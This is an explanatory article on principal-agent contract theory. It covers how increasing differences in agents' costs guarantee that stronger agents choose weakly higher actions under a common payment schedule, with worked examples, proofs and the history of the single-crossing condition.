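# Increasing differences in agents' costs and why stronger agents choose higher actions in principal-agent contracts

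## What does the principal choose, and why do differences between agents matter?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something. The agent bears the cost of the work and the principal enjoys the result, so their interests differ. Examples include a firm that hires a salesperson, a landlord who lets a farm to a tenant, and a government department that buys from a supplier whose costs it does not know. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies what payments the principal should promise. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 prize in economic sciences for their work in it. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives the scientific background to the award.

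Agents differ in what the work costs them, and this matters when the principal has to offer them all the same terms. Suppose that a stronger agent's cost advantage over a weaker one grows with each higher action, a condition economists call increasing differences. Then the stronger agent never chooses a lower action than the weaker one, whatever the payments are. Stating this result exactly requires a model of the payments and of the choices each party makes.

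### The model

*Optimal Common Contract with Heterogeneous Agents* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies one principal who faces n agents, each of whom takes one of m actions. Action j brings the principal a reward r(j), whoever takes it. The agents differ in their costs, and action j costs agent i a nonnegative amount c(i,j). The principal announces a payment schedule t(1), ..., t(m) and pays t(j) to any agent who takes action j. This is a common contract because the same schedule applies to every agent.

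An agent i who takes action j ends up with

t(j) − c(i,j),

and each agent picks the action that makes this number largest. Write j(i) for the action that agent i picks. The principal then earns

Σ [r(j(i)) − t(j(i))], summed over the agents i = 1, ..., n.

The principal controls only the payments. The work and the agents determine the rewards and costs, and each agent chooses their own action. The principal can work out in advance how each agent would respond to each possible payment schedule, then announce the schedule whose responses earn the principal the most.

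Besides the m actions there is a zero action, which represents refusing the contract. It costs every agent 0, earns the principal 0 and carries no payment. Because it is always available, no agent ends up with less than 0, so the model needs no separate individual rationality (or participation) constraint to keep agents from signing a contract that leaves them worse off. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, also assume an action that costs every kind of agent nothing, which lets them leave out the participation constraint.

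When an agent finds two actions equally good, the convention in this literature is that the agent takes the one that earns the principal more. A convention is needed because ties are normal under a best contract. If an agent strictly preferred the intended action, the principal could often pay a little less for it and keep the difference. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, instead removes the ambiguity by writing a recommended action into the contract. The choice between these approaches matters little. As Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) point out in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, the principal can get as close as desired to the result of the favourable tie-break by adding an arbitrarily small amount to the payments.

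Most of the literature also imposes limited liability, the rule that payments to the agent cannot be negative. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, justify the rule by the unequal roles of the two sides and add that it excludes trivial but unrealistic solutions. In this model, the rule costs the principal nothing. No agent would accept a fine for taking an action when doing nothing is free, so a payment of 0 works just as well as a negative one. Limited liability matters when the principal pays for results that the agent does not fully control, because fines for bad results would then be a useful incentive.

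### Two agents on one schedule

A small example from Xiao and colleagues, with two agents and two actions, shows why differences between agents make the principal's problem hard.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to the principal | 8 | 10 |
| Cost to agent 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Cost to agent 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the principal could offer each agent a separate contract, she would pay agent 1 exactly 5 for action 1 and keep 3, since action 2 would leave her only 10 − 9 = 1. She would pay agent 2 exactly 2 for action 2 and keep 8, compared with 4 from action 1. In total, she would earn 3 + 8 = 11.

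If the principal puts the same two payments, 5 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, on a single schedule, agent 1 behaves as before, but agent 2 switches to action 1. Action 1 now yields agent 2 a payoff of 5 − 4 = 1, while action 2 yields 2 − 2 = 0. The principal earns 3 from each agent, 6 in all. The principal included the payment of 5 to get agent 1 to take action 1, but agent 2 can collect it too, and at a lower cost. Under a common contract, the payment for any action is available to every agent, including those the principal would prefer to take a different action.

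To win agent 2 back, the principal must raise the payment for action 2 from 2 to 3. Agent 2 then gets 1 from either action, and the tie goes the principal's way. Agent 1 is not tempted, because an action that costs 9 and pays 3 is a bad bargain. The principal earns 8 − 5 = 3 from agent 1 and 10 − 3 = 7 from agent 2, which makes 10. (A principal who would rather not rely on ties could pay 5.01 and 3.02, and earn 9.97.)

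No schedule does better than 10, and one can check this by going through what agent 1 might do:

- If agent 1 takes action 1, the payment for it is at least 5, so agent 2 can always get at least 1. Keeping agent 2 on action 2 therefore costs at least 3, and the total is at most 3 + 7 = 10.
- If agent 1 takes the zero action, the principal earns at most the 8 that agent 2 can bring.
- If agent 1 takes action 2, the payment for it is at least 9. The principal then keeps at most 1 from agent 1 and at most 1 from agent 2, who would want at least 11 to move to action 1.

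The gap between 11 and 10 goes to agent 2. Both agents do the same work as under separate contracts, at the same cost, so the total gain is still 11, but agent 2 now receives 3 for work that costs 2. An agent's rent is the amount the agent receives beyond the cost of the chosen action, so agent 2's rent is 1. This equals 5 − 4, the difference between what agent 1's action costs agent 1 and what it would cost agent 2. The principal accepts this rent because dropping agent 1 would save 1 in rent but lose 3 in earnings.

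This is also the place to define incentive compatibility. Suppose the principal intends action j(i) for each agent i. The schedule is incentive compatible if every agent does at least as well with the intended action as with any other:

t(j(i)) − c(i,j(i)) ≥ t(j) − c(i,j) for every action j, the zero action included.

If the principal intends action 1 for agent 1 and action 2 for agent 2, payments of 5 and 2 fail this test, but payments of 5 and 3 pass. A tie also passes because the inequality is weak.

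The same failure appears in the standard textbook model, where the numbers are quantities of a good. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, consider a principal who buys from a supplier whose cost per unit is either low or high. A principal who knew the cost would order a larger quantity from the low-cost supplier than from the high-cost one, and would pay each its cost. If the principal doesn't know the cost and offers both deals, the low-cost supplier takes the one meant for the high-cost supplier. It makes the smaller quantity and keeps the cost difference on every unit. To prevent this, the principal has to leave the low-cost supplier a rent, just as agent 2 has to receive 3 instead of 2.

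### Many known agents, or one agent of unknown type

In the example, the principal knows exactly who the agents are and what their work costs, but must offer them all the same terms, a rule Xiao and colleagues justify by fairness. In the supplier model, there is only one agent, and the principal cannot tailor the contract because it does not know that agent's costs. The two problems are mathematically the same.

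To see why, replace the n known agents by a single agent who has one of n types. A type is a privately known feature of the agent, here the list of costs. Type i has the costs that agent i had, and each type is equally likely. The principal posts one schedule. Type i looks at the payments and at its own costs, and picks the action with the largest t(j) − c(i,j), which is exactly what agent i did. So every schedule leads to the same choices as before. The principal's expected payoff is now

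(1/n) Σ [r(j(i)) − t(j(i))],

the old total divided by n. Dividing every possible payoff by the same number does not change which schedule comes out on top. In the example, the best schedule for one agent who is equally likely to have either cost list is again 5 and 3, and it earns 5 on average where the two known agents earned 10 for certain. A result about either problem is therefore a result about the other, and the literature treats it that way. Guruganesh and colleagues, who work with a single agent of unknown type, describe what Xiao and colleagues proved for several agents as results about an agent with multiple types.

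The agent's types need not be equally likely. Castiglioni and colleagues allow any probabilities and weight the principal's payoff from each type by its probability. With known agents, this corresponds to having several identical copies of some of them. The weights can change the best schedule. Let p be the probability that the agent has agent 1's costs. Payments of 5 and 3 then earn 3p + 7(1 − p) on average. A principal who gives up on type 1, and pays 0 and 2, earns 8(1 − p). Giving up is better once p falls below one quarter or, with known agents, once there are more than three copies of agent 2 for every agent 1. The total rent paid to that many strong agents is more than the weak agent brings in.

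The equivalence assumes that each agent's pay depends only on that agent's own action and that rewards add up across agents. It would fail for a team whose joint effort determines a single outcome, a setting that Xiao and colleagues explicitly distinguish from their own. The principal must also care only about the average payoff and not about risk, since the total from n known agents is certain and the payoff from one unknown agent is not.

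If the principal can see which action the agent takes, offering a menu of contracts is no better than offering a single contract, even when the principal doesn't know the agent's type. A menu is a set of payment schedules from which the agent picks one. An agent who plans to take action j will pick the schedule that pays most for j, so the menu works like a single schedule that lists the highest payment on offer for each action.

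### Private type and hidden action

Contract theory distinguishes two kinds of information that a principal may lack. In adverse selection, the agent has private information about costs or ability. In moral hazard, the agent may do something that the principal cannot observe. Both terms come from insurance, where people who know they are ill are keener to buy health cover (adverse selection) and people who have cover may take less care (moral hazard).

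The older terms, "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", are not ideal. Carroll observes that in many models of private information, nothing about who selects what is adverse. Laffont and Martimort think "hidden knowledge" is probably a better expression than "adverse selection", although they keep the classic term. "Private type" and "hidden action" are plainer names for the same two things.

*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) distinguishes four cases by whether the principal knows the agent's type and whether it sees the agent's action. If the principal knows the type and sees the action, the problem is trivial, because it can choose the action that leaves the largest surplus and pay the agent's cost, as in the separate contracts above. If the type is known but the action is hidden, we have the classic hidden-action model, in which the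 principal sees only a random outcome and can pay only for outcomes. For example, a company may be able to count sales but not watch its salesperson's effort. If the type is private but the action is visible, we have the problem of this section. If the type is private and the action is hidden, incentive compatibility is more demanding, because the agent must find it best both to report the true type and to take the action recommended for that type.

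In this model, the principal can know which action the agent took without supervising the work directly. Xiao and colleagues assume that each action leads to its outcome with certainty, so the principal can infer the action from the result, as long as different actions lead to results the principal can tell apart. Carroll gives the example of a worker whose effort determines output exactly, but whose ability is private. The employer never sees the effort, but does see the output, and can pay for each level of it. Some economists call this "false moral hazard" because it looks like a problem of hidden effort, but the employer lacks only knowledge of what a given output costs this particular worker. As long as no noise comes between the action and the result, the principal is in the same position and can set a payment for each action, but cannot vary that payment from agent to agent.

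## What does it mean for costs to obey increasing differences?

In the two-agent table above, agent 2's cost is lower than agent 1's by 5 − 4 = 1 for action 1 and by 9 − 2 = 7 for action 2. Agent 2 is therefore the stronger agent, and action 2 is the higher action because agent 2's advantage is larger there. Costs obey increasing differences if one can order all the agents and actions in a table this way, however many there are.

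### The definition

Xiao and colleagues state the condition for n agents and m actions. Costs obey increasing differences if there is some numbering of the agents and some numbering of the actions such that, for every pair of agents i < k,

0 < c(i,1) − c(k,1) < c(i,2) − c(k,2) < ... < c(i,m) − c(k,m).

Agent i is the weaker of the two and agent k the stronger. The difference c(i,j) − c(k,j) is how much less action j costs the stronger agent. This difference must be positive at the lowest action and strictly increase with each higher action. The actions can be numbered in any order, as long as the same numbering works for every pair of agents.

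Suppose that three agents have costs per unit of effort of 4, 2 and 1, and that three actions require 1, 2 and 4 units of effort. The cost of an action to an agent is the agent's cost per unit multiplied by the units of effort the action requires.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward to the principal | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Cost to agent 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
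| Cost to agent 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Cost to agent 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gap between agents 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gap between agents 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gap between agents 1 and 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Every gap is positive, and the gaps in each row increase from left to right. So these costs obey increasing differences, and the agents and actions are already in the right order.

The zero action fits the same pattern, with a gap of 0 between any two agents. Xiao and colleagues count it as action 0. Adding it to the table as a column on the left makes the gaps between agents 1 and 2 equal to 0, 2, 4 and 8. Requiring a positive gap at action 1 is then the same as requiring the gap to grow from action 0 to action 1.

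### Checking a table of costs

Taken literally, the definition involves every pair of agents and every pair of actions. With 10 agents and 10 actions plus the zero action, that means 45 × 55 = 2,475 comparisons. Comparing only neighbouring agents at neighbouring actions is enough, and takes 9 × 10 = 90. The reason is that gaps add up:

c(1,j) − c(3,j) = [c(1,j) − c(2,j)] + [c(2,j) − c(3,j)].

If both brackets grow with j, so does their sum. In the example, the gaps 3, 6, 12 between agents 1 and 3 are the sums of 2, 4, 8 and 1, 2, 4. The same argument covers agents who are further apart. The argument for actions is simpler, since a gap that grows from action 1 to action 2 and from action 2 to action 3 must also grow from action 1 to action 3.

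A real table will rarely arrive with its rows and columns in the right order. Xiao and colleagues find both orders by sorting, after which a check of neighbours settles whether the condition holds:

1. Pick any one action and sort the agents by their cost for it, from the most expensive agent to the cheapest.
2. Pick any two agents, subtract the stronger agent's cost from the weaker agent's at each action, and sort the actions from the smallest gap to the largest.
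3. With the table in this order, check that the gaps between each agent and the next are positive and grow strictly from each action to the next.

(In the second step, Xiao and colleagues write the gap the other way round, as strong minus weak. Those numbers are negative, and one has to sort them from largest to smallest.)

Suppose the example is scrambled, with cost rows (2, 8, 4), (1, 4, 2) and (4, 16, 8). The costs in the first column are 2, 1 and 4, so the third row belongs to the weakest agent, the first row to the middle agent and the second row to the strongest. The gaps between the weakest agent and the middle one are 4 − 2 = 2, 16 − 8 = 8 and 8 − 4 = 4. The gaps must increase from left to right, so the last two columns have to be swapped, which restores the original table.

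If the condition holds, the sorted order is the same whichever action and agents are used for sorting. A stronger agent has a lower cost at every action, so every column ranks the agents the same way, and the cost gaps between any two agents rank the actions the same way. Sorting therefore produces the only order that could work, so if the check in the third step fails, the costs do not obey increasing differences under any numbering. Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps for the agents and m log m for the actions, and the check takes about n times m.

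### Equivalent forms

Moving terms across the inequality gives a version with four entries of the table. For any weaker agent i and stronger agent k, and any lower action j and higher action h,

c(i,j) + c(k,h) < c(i,h) + c(k,j).

On the left, the weaker agent takes the lower action and the stronger agent takes the higher one. On the right, they have swapped. So if two agents split two actions between them, one each, the total cost is lower when the stronger agent takes the higher action. For agents 1 and 2 and actions 1 and 2 in the example, the total is 4 + 4 = 8 with that assignment and 8 + 2 = 10 after the swap.

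Mathematicians call this inequality, with ≤ in place of <, the Monge property of a matrix. *Estimation of Monge Matrices* (Hütter, Mao and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Gaspard Monge's work on optimal transport, the problem of moving goods to their destinations at the lowest total cost, and notes that matrices with this property are also called "submodular". The condition of Xiao and colleagues is somewhat stricter than the Monge property because it rules out equal gaps and requires the stronger agent to have a lower cost at every action.

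Adding a constant to every entry in a row or column of a Monge matrix preserves the Monge property, because the constant appears once on each side of the four-entry inequality and cancels. Under a common contract, the payment t(j) is such a constant for the column of action j. The principal can therefore use payments to change how attractive an action is, but cannot change how a stronger agent's advantage varies from action to action. This is why increasing differences in costs alone can guarantee that stronger agents choose weakly higher actions under any payments.

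The same fact makes it easy to sort agents by strength. For matrices in general, Hütter and colleagues call it nontrivial even to check whether the rows and columns can be reordered to give a Monge matrix. Deineko and Filonenko devised an algorithm that finds such an ordering if there is one, and *Interval matrices with Monge property* (2019) extends it to matrices whose entries are ranges of values. Part of the difficulty is that adding a constant to a row changes the size of its entries but not where the row belongs, so sorting rows by size doesn't work in general. In the contract problem, the zero action costs every agent 0, so no such constant can be added. If costs obey increasing differences, then an agent with a lower cost than another for any action is the stronger agent.

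If strength and action can vary continuously, a derivative takes the place of the comparison between neighbours. Write C(s,x) for the cost of action x to an agent of strength s. Between a weaker agent s and a stronger agent s′, the gap grows from action x to a higher action x′ by

[C(s,x′) − C(s′,x′)] − [C(s,x) − C(s′,x)] = −∫∫ ∂²C/∂s∂x,

where the integral runs over all strengths from s to s′ and all actions from x to x′. If the cross-partial derivative ∂²C/∂s∂x is negative everywhere, the gap grows between any two actions. In economic terms, the marginal cost of the action, ∂C/∂x, falls as strength rises. For the cost C = x/s, for instance, marginal cost is 1/s and the cross-partial derivative is −1/s².

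The derivative does not capture a jump in cost when the action first rises above zero. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, considers a firm that pays a fixed cost only if it produces something. For the weak version of the condition to hold at zero output as well, the parameter that lowers marginal cost must not raise the fixed cost. The same applies to agents who face a set-up cost, such as buying tools. A stronger agent with more expensive tools could have higher total costs than a weaker agent for small actions and lower ones for large actions, so the stronger agent's cost advantage would start out negative.

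The easiest way to satisfy the condition is the product form used in the example, c(i,j) = a(i)e(j), where a(i) is agent i's cost per unit of effort and e(j) is the effort that action j requires. The gap between agents i and k is then

[a(i) − a(k)] × e(j).

This gap is positive whenever agent k has the lower cost per unit, and it grows whenever the higher action takes more effort. Alon and colleagues build their model on costs of this form. Adding an expense that depends on the action but is the same for every agent, such as materials, preserves increasing differences because the expense cancels out of every gap. But costs can obey increasing differences without having the product form. In the two-agent table of Xiao and colleagues, agent 1's cost is 5/4 times agent 2's at action 1 and 9/2 times agent 2's at action 2, whereas a product form would make this ratio the same at every action.

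### Which differences increase?

The condition's name can be confusing because, by the textbook definition, the cost has *decreasing* differences in action and strength. Under that definition, as Sarver gives it, a function f(x,t) has increasing differences if raising x adds at least as much to f when t is high as when t is low. Here x is the action and t is the agent's strength. In the three-agent example, moving from action 1 to action 2 adds 4 to agent 1's cost, 2 to agent 2's and 1 to agent 3's, so the increase in cost shrinks as strength rises.

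The agent's payoff is the payment minus the cost, so the minus sign reverses the inequality. Suppose action 2 pays 3 more than action 1. Switching from action 1 to action 2 then changes agent 1's payoff by 3 − 4 = −1, agent 2's by 3 − 2 = 1 and agent 3's by 3 − 1 = 2. The change is larger for stronger agents, so the payoff has increasing differences. Sarver makes the same point about a monopolist, whose profit has increasing differences in output and some parameter when its cost has decreasing differences in them.

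When Xiao and colleagues write that the costs obey increasing differences, they mean that the weaker agent's cost minus the stronger agent's cost increases as the action rises. The numbering of types can also cause confusion, because many models number types by their cost per unit, so a higher number means a weaker type. The cost function then has increasing differences in the textbook sense too, although the agents are the same. The safest way to compare two works is to check whether moving to a higher action always adds less to the stronger agent's cost than to the weaker agent's. If it does in both, the condition is the same.

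### What the condition does not mean

Costs obey increasing differences when the gap between a weaker and a stronger agent's costs grows as the action gets higher. Lower costs at every action are not enough. Suppose that agent 1's costs for three actions are 4, 8 and 16 and agent 2's are 2, 6 and 14, perhaps because agent 2 lives nearer to the workplace and saves 2 on travel whatever the task. Agent 2's cost is lower by 2 at every action, so the costs do not obey increasing differences. Both agents would need the same extra payment to move from one of these actions to another.

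Actions are ordered by the gap between the agents' costs for each action, so a higher action need not bring a higher reward or cost more. Xiao and colleagues informally describe stronger agents as those who produce a given reward at less cost, but rewards do not appear in their definition. If the rewards of 8 and 10 in the two-agent table were swapped, action 2 would still be the higher action. In that table, action 2 costs agent 1 more than action 1 does, but it costs agent 2 less. A higher action can even cost every agent less. If two actions cost one agent 10 and 6 and another agent 9 and 2, the gaps are 1 and 4, so the second action is higher although it costs both agents less. In the three-agent example, gap, cost and reward all rank the actions the same way, but the condition does not require this.

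Because the gaps alone determine the order, the condition rules out very little when there are only two agents. If one agent has lower costs at every action and no two gaps are equal, numbering the actions from the smallest gap to the largest makes the costs obey increasing differences. The condition becomes more restrictive with three agents, because the gaps between agents 1 and 2 must put the actions in the same order as the gaps between agents 2 and 3. If agent 2's advantage over agent 1 is largest at one action and agent 3's advantage over agent 2 is largest at a different one, no numbering works, even if each agent has lower costs than the one before at every action.

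The condition quickly becomes more restrictive as the numbers of agents and actions grow. For a rough calculation, suppose the cost gaps between neighbouring agents were independent random draws from one continuous distribution. Each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs would then be equally likely to produce any of the m! possible orders of the actions, and all the pairs would agree with probability (1/m!)ⁿ⁻². This is 1/6 for three agents and three actions, and 1 in 13,824 for five agents and four actions. Actual costs are not random draws, and the orders may well agree if a single trait such as speed or skill drives all the differences between agents. But a table with many agents and no such common cause will almost certainly fail the condition.

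### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates the algorithmic work on contracts. *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains* (2024) traces the use of such conditions in contract design to 1970s papers by Michael Spence, James Mirrlees, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could use education to infer the productivity of applicants when they cannot observe it directly. His "critical assumption" is that education costs productive people less. In his numerical example, y units of education cost y for a group with productivity 1 and y/2 for a group with productivity 2. The difference in cost, y/2, grows with y, so this is an early case of the product form. Employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. If y* is 1.5, members of the more productive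 group get the education because they end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, compared with 1 without it. Members of the other group don't, because they would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. The groups separate in the same way for any y* between 1 and 2.

Spence states the assumption only as lower cost, without mentioning a growing gap. Lower cost is enough for this wage schedule because nobody has a reason to choose any level of education other than 0 and y*. The cost gap is 0 at 0, so if it is positive at y*, it has grown. The distinction between lower cost and a growing gap matters only when more than two levels are worth choosing.

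Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, had already treated a continuum of skill levels. The government is the principal. It cannot tax skill directly, so it sets one schedule for everyone that states how much a person may consume after supplying a given quantity of labour. A person of skill n who works for a time y supplies ny units of labour. Mirrlees assumes that the more people already work, the more extra consumption they need to make up for a one per cent increase in their work. A more skilled person needs less time to supply a given quantity of labour, and so needs less extra consumption to supply a little more. Under this assumption, Mirrlees shows that some schedule can induce a given pattern of labour supply if and only if the labour supplied never falls as skill rises and nobody has to work more than the time available.

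Economists now call this kind of condition the Spence–Mirrlees or single-crossing condition. The second name comes from a graph with the action on the horizontal axis and the payment on the vertical axis. Each curve joins the combinations of action and payment that an agent finds equally good. It rises with the action because the agent wants more money for more costly work. The weaker agent's curves are steeper than the stronger agent's at every point, so a curve of one can cross a curve of the other only once. When agents value money one for one, as they do here, steeper curves for weaker agents mean that the gap in costs grows with the action. Mirrlees needed the more general version because in his model the value of extra consumption can depend on how much a person already has.

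The actions in the contract problem form a finite list, so analysing it requires a result that doesn't depend on smooth curves. *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (Topkis, 1978) gave general conditions under which the best choice rises with a parameter. As Sarver explains, the older method of differentiating the condition for a maximum requires a smooth, concave objective and a solution away from the boundary. Topkis's theorem requires only increasing differences in the objective, and it holds for separate points as well as for intervals. Applied to an agent's payoff, with strength as the parameter, it covers any payment schedule, however irregular. Theorists continue to study problems where the condition doesn't hold throughout. For example, *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing* (Araujo, Parra and Vieira, 2026) analyses contracts for which it holds over one range of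 types and decisions and fails over another.

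## Why do stronger agents then choose weakly higher actions?

If costs obey increasing differences, then under any payment schedule a stronger agent chooses an action at least as high as a weaker agent's. Xiao and colleagues prove this monotone-action property by comparing two agents, each of whom could have taken the other's action but did not.

### The proof

Take a weaker agent i and a stronger agent k who face the same schedule. Suppose that the property fails, so that the weaker agent takes the higher of two actions, h, and the stronger agent takes the lower one, j. Agent i must do at least as well with h as with j:

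t(h) − c(i,h) ≥ t(j) − c(i,j).

Agent k must do at least as well with j as with h:

t(j) − c(k,j) ≥ t(h) − c(k,h).

Now add the two inequalities. Both sides of the sum contain t(h) + t(j), so the payments cancel and only costs remain:

−c(i,h) − c(k,j) ≥ −c(i,j) − c(k,h).

Rearranging gives

c(i,h) − c(k,h) ≤ c(i,j) − c(k,j).

The gap between the two agents' costs would therefore be no larger at the higher action than at the lower one. This contradicts increasing differences, under which the gap is strictly larger at the higher action. So the stronger agent's action is at least as high as the weaker agent's. Since this holds for every pair, the chosen actions satisfy j(1) ≤ j(2) ≤ ... ≤ j(n).

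In the three-agent example, no contract can make agent 1 choose action 3 while the stronger agent 2 chooses action 2. Moving from action 2 to action 3 costs agent 1 an extra 8, agent 2 an extra 4 and agent 3 an extra 2. Agent 1 will take action 3 over action 2 only if action 3 pays at least 8 more. Agent 2 will take action 2 over action 3 only if action 3 pays at most 4 more, so no pay difference satisfies both conditions. For any pay difference, the agents who prefer action 3 to action 2 are those whose extra cost is below it, and these are always the strongest agents.

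The proof also covers the case where j is the zero action, which pays 0 and has a cost gap of 0, because the definition requires a positive gap at action 1. The gap is then positive at every other action too, so a stronger agent never turns down a schedule on which a weaker agent strictly gains. This can fail without the requirement. Suppose actions 1 and 2 cost one agent 4 and 8, and another agent 5 and 6. The gap grows from −1 to 2, but if the principal pays 4.5 for action 1 and nothing for action 2, the first agent accepts and the second refuses.

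### What the proof requires of the payments

The proof holds for any payments, even ones that don't rise with the action or don't make sense for the principal. For instance, the principal in the three-agent example could post payments of 12, 3 and 17.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 12 | 3 | 17 |
| Agent 1's payoff | 8 | −5 | 1 |
| Agent 2's payoff | 10 | −1 | 9 |
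| Agent 3's payoff | 11 | 1 | 13 |

Agents 1 and 2 take action 1, and agent 3 takes action 3. The rewards from actions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 15 and 20, so the principal loses 2 on each of the first two agents and earns 3 on the third. The principal would have done better by posting no payments, but stronger agents still choose weakly higher actions. This also holds if payments are random, as long as their odds depend only on the action and agents care only about the average payment.

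The proof requires that the two agents face the same payments. Under separate contracts, the payments for h in agent i's and agent k's inequalities would differ and would not cancel. For example, a principal who offers agent 1 a payment of 17 for action 3 alone, and agent 3 a payment of 2 for action 1 alone, gets the highest action from the weakest agent.

The proof also assumes that the agents value money equally. If each unit of money is instead worth v(i) to agent i, the agent's payoff is v(i)t(j) − c(i,j). Dividing this by v(i) gives t(j) − c(i,j)/v(i) and does not change which action is best. Sarver describes this technique for maximisation problems in general and warns that the divisor can depend on the parameter but not on the choice. The proof therefore still works if the adjusted costs c(i,j)/v(i) have increasing differences. A skilled agent who cares little about extra money has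 high adjusted costs and may count as a weak agent.

### The converse

If the gap shrinks between any two actions, some schedule breaks the property. Suppose that the gap between a weaker agent i and a stronger agent k is smaller at a higher action h than at a lower action j. Moving terms across the inequality gives

c(i,h) − c(i,j) < c(k,h) − c(k,j),

so moving up from j to h adds less to the weaker agent's cost than to the stronger agent's. Choose any number D strictly between these two extra costs, and let action h pay D more than action j. Agent i then strictly prefers h to j, and agent k strictly prefers j to h.

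The principal still has to keep both agents away from all the other actions. To do so, it can pay nothing for those actions and raise the payments for j and h together, keeping the difference at D, until both agents gain from accepting. Agent i then takes the higher action and agent k the lower one. (If j is the zero action, its payment stays at 0 and the payment for h is D itself.)

Here is an example in which each agent has lower costs than the one before, but the condition fails.

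| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Extra cost of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to agent 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Cost to agent 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Cost to agent 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

From action 1 to action 2, the cost gap between agents 1 and 2 shrinks from 3 to 1, while the gap between agents 2 and 3 grows from 1 to 5. Suppose the principal pays 10 for action 1 and 15 for action 2. After costs, agent 1 gets 4 from action 1 and 5 from action 2, agent 2 gets 7 and 6, and agent 3 gets 8 and 11. So the weakest and strongest agents take action 2, and the middle agent takes action 1. Renumbering the actions doesn't fix the order, because the middle agent would then take a higher action than the strongest.

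If the gap is the same at both actions, the two extra costs are equal, so no D lies strictly between them. No schedule can then make the weaker agent strictly prefer the higher action while the stronger agent strictly prefers the lower one. The converse therefore shows only that the gap must never shrink, which is the weak form of the condition.

Even the weak form is necessary only if the property must hold for all schedules. Under one particular schedule, the agents may happen to choose in the right order even if the costs violate the condition. In the last example, suppose that the two actions bring rewards of 10 and 30. The principal's best schedule pays nothing for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and all three agents take action 2, which is consistent with the property. If higher actions cost every agent more, the weak form is still necessary when we consider only schedules that pay more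 for higher actions. Both extra costs are then positive, so D is positive too, and the schedule that breaks the property pays more for h than for j.

### Topkis's theorem and ties

Topkis's theorem, of which the monotone-action property is a case, has a proof of one line, which Sarver gives and which also settles what happens when agents are indifferent. Write u(i,j) for agent i's payoff, t(j) − c(i,j). Suppose that h is a best action for the weaker agent i, that j is a best action for the stronger agent k, and that h is higher than j. If the gap in costs never shrinks, then

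0 ≤ u(i,h) − u(i,j) ≤ u(k,h) − u(k,j) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because h is best for agent i, and the last because j is best for agent k. The middle one is the weak form of increasing differences. Since the chain begins and ends with 0, every term equals 0, and both agents are indifferent between h and j. If the gap strictly grows, the middle inequality is strict and the chain cannot hold. This is the result of Xiao and colleagues.

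Economists describe the weak case with the strong set order, a way of comparing sets of best actions. The stronger agent's set is higher in this order if, whenever an action in the weaker agent's set is higher than one in the stronger agent's set, both actions belong to both sets. The weaker agent may then choose a higher action than the stronger agent, but only when both agents are indifferent between the two actions.

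The agents who differ only in their travel costs show how this can happen. The weaker agent's costs are 4, 8 and 16 and the stronger agent's are 2, 6 and 14, so the gap is 2 at every action. If the principal pays 6, 10 and 0, the weaker agent gets 2 from either of the first two actions, and the stronger agent gets 4 from either. Both agents' set of best actions is {1, 2}. Since each is indifferent between the two, the weaker agent might take action 2 and the stronger agent action 1. The highest action in the stronger agent's set is still at least as high as the highest in the weaker agent's, and the same is true of the lowest.

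When the gaps are strict, a stronger agent never chooses a lower action than a weaker one, however the agents break ties. In the three-agent example, which has strict gaps, if the principal pays 5, 7 and 0, the best actions for agents 1, 2 and 3 are {1}, {1, 2} and {2}. No choice from these sets puts a stronger agent below a weaker one. Under strict gaps, two agents can share at most one best action, because they cannot both be indifferent between the same two actions.

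*Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022) restates a general version of this result. It requires only that the stronger agent strictly prefers the higher of two actions whenever the weaker agent finds it at least as good as the lower one. Then every best choice of the stronger agent is at least as high as every best choice of the weaker one.

Under strict gaps, the property therefore holds without the usual convention that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers. Under weak gaps, the convention nearly restores the property, because the principal earns the same amount from an action, r(j) − t(j), whichever agent takes it. If two agents are both indifferent between the same two actions, they take the same one under the convention, unless the principal is also indifferent. A fixed rule for such ties, such as taking the higher action,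 removes the remaining reversals.

### Single crossing and the effect of payments

Increasing differences is more than one needs if the payments never change. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for best choices to rise with a parameter. For actions in a single list, it is the single-crossing property of the payoff:

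- if the weaker agent finds a higher action at least as good as a lower one, so does the stronger agent;
- if the weaker agent strictly prefers the higher action, so does the stronger agent.

As strength rises, the gain from moving to a higher action can therefore change from negative to positive but never back. The condition is necessary in that, if it fails, best choices will be in the wrong order for some set of available actions. Sarver shows that sets of two actions are enough to reveal a failure. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) points out that Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, like Topkis's, holds for finite lists of actions and irregular payoffs.

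Wolitzky, in *Monotone Comparative Statics, with Applications to Producer Theory*, explains that increasing differences cannot be the minimal condition. It is a cardinal property, meaning that it depends on the size of payoff differences, but an agent's best action depends only on how the agent ranks the actions. Stretching one agent's payoff scale can therefore break increasing differences without changing any choice. It preserves the single-crossing property, which depends only on rankings.

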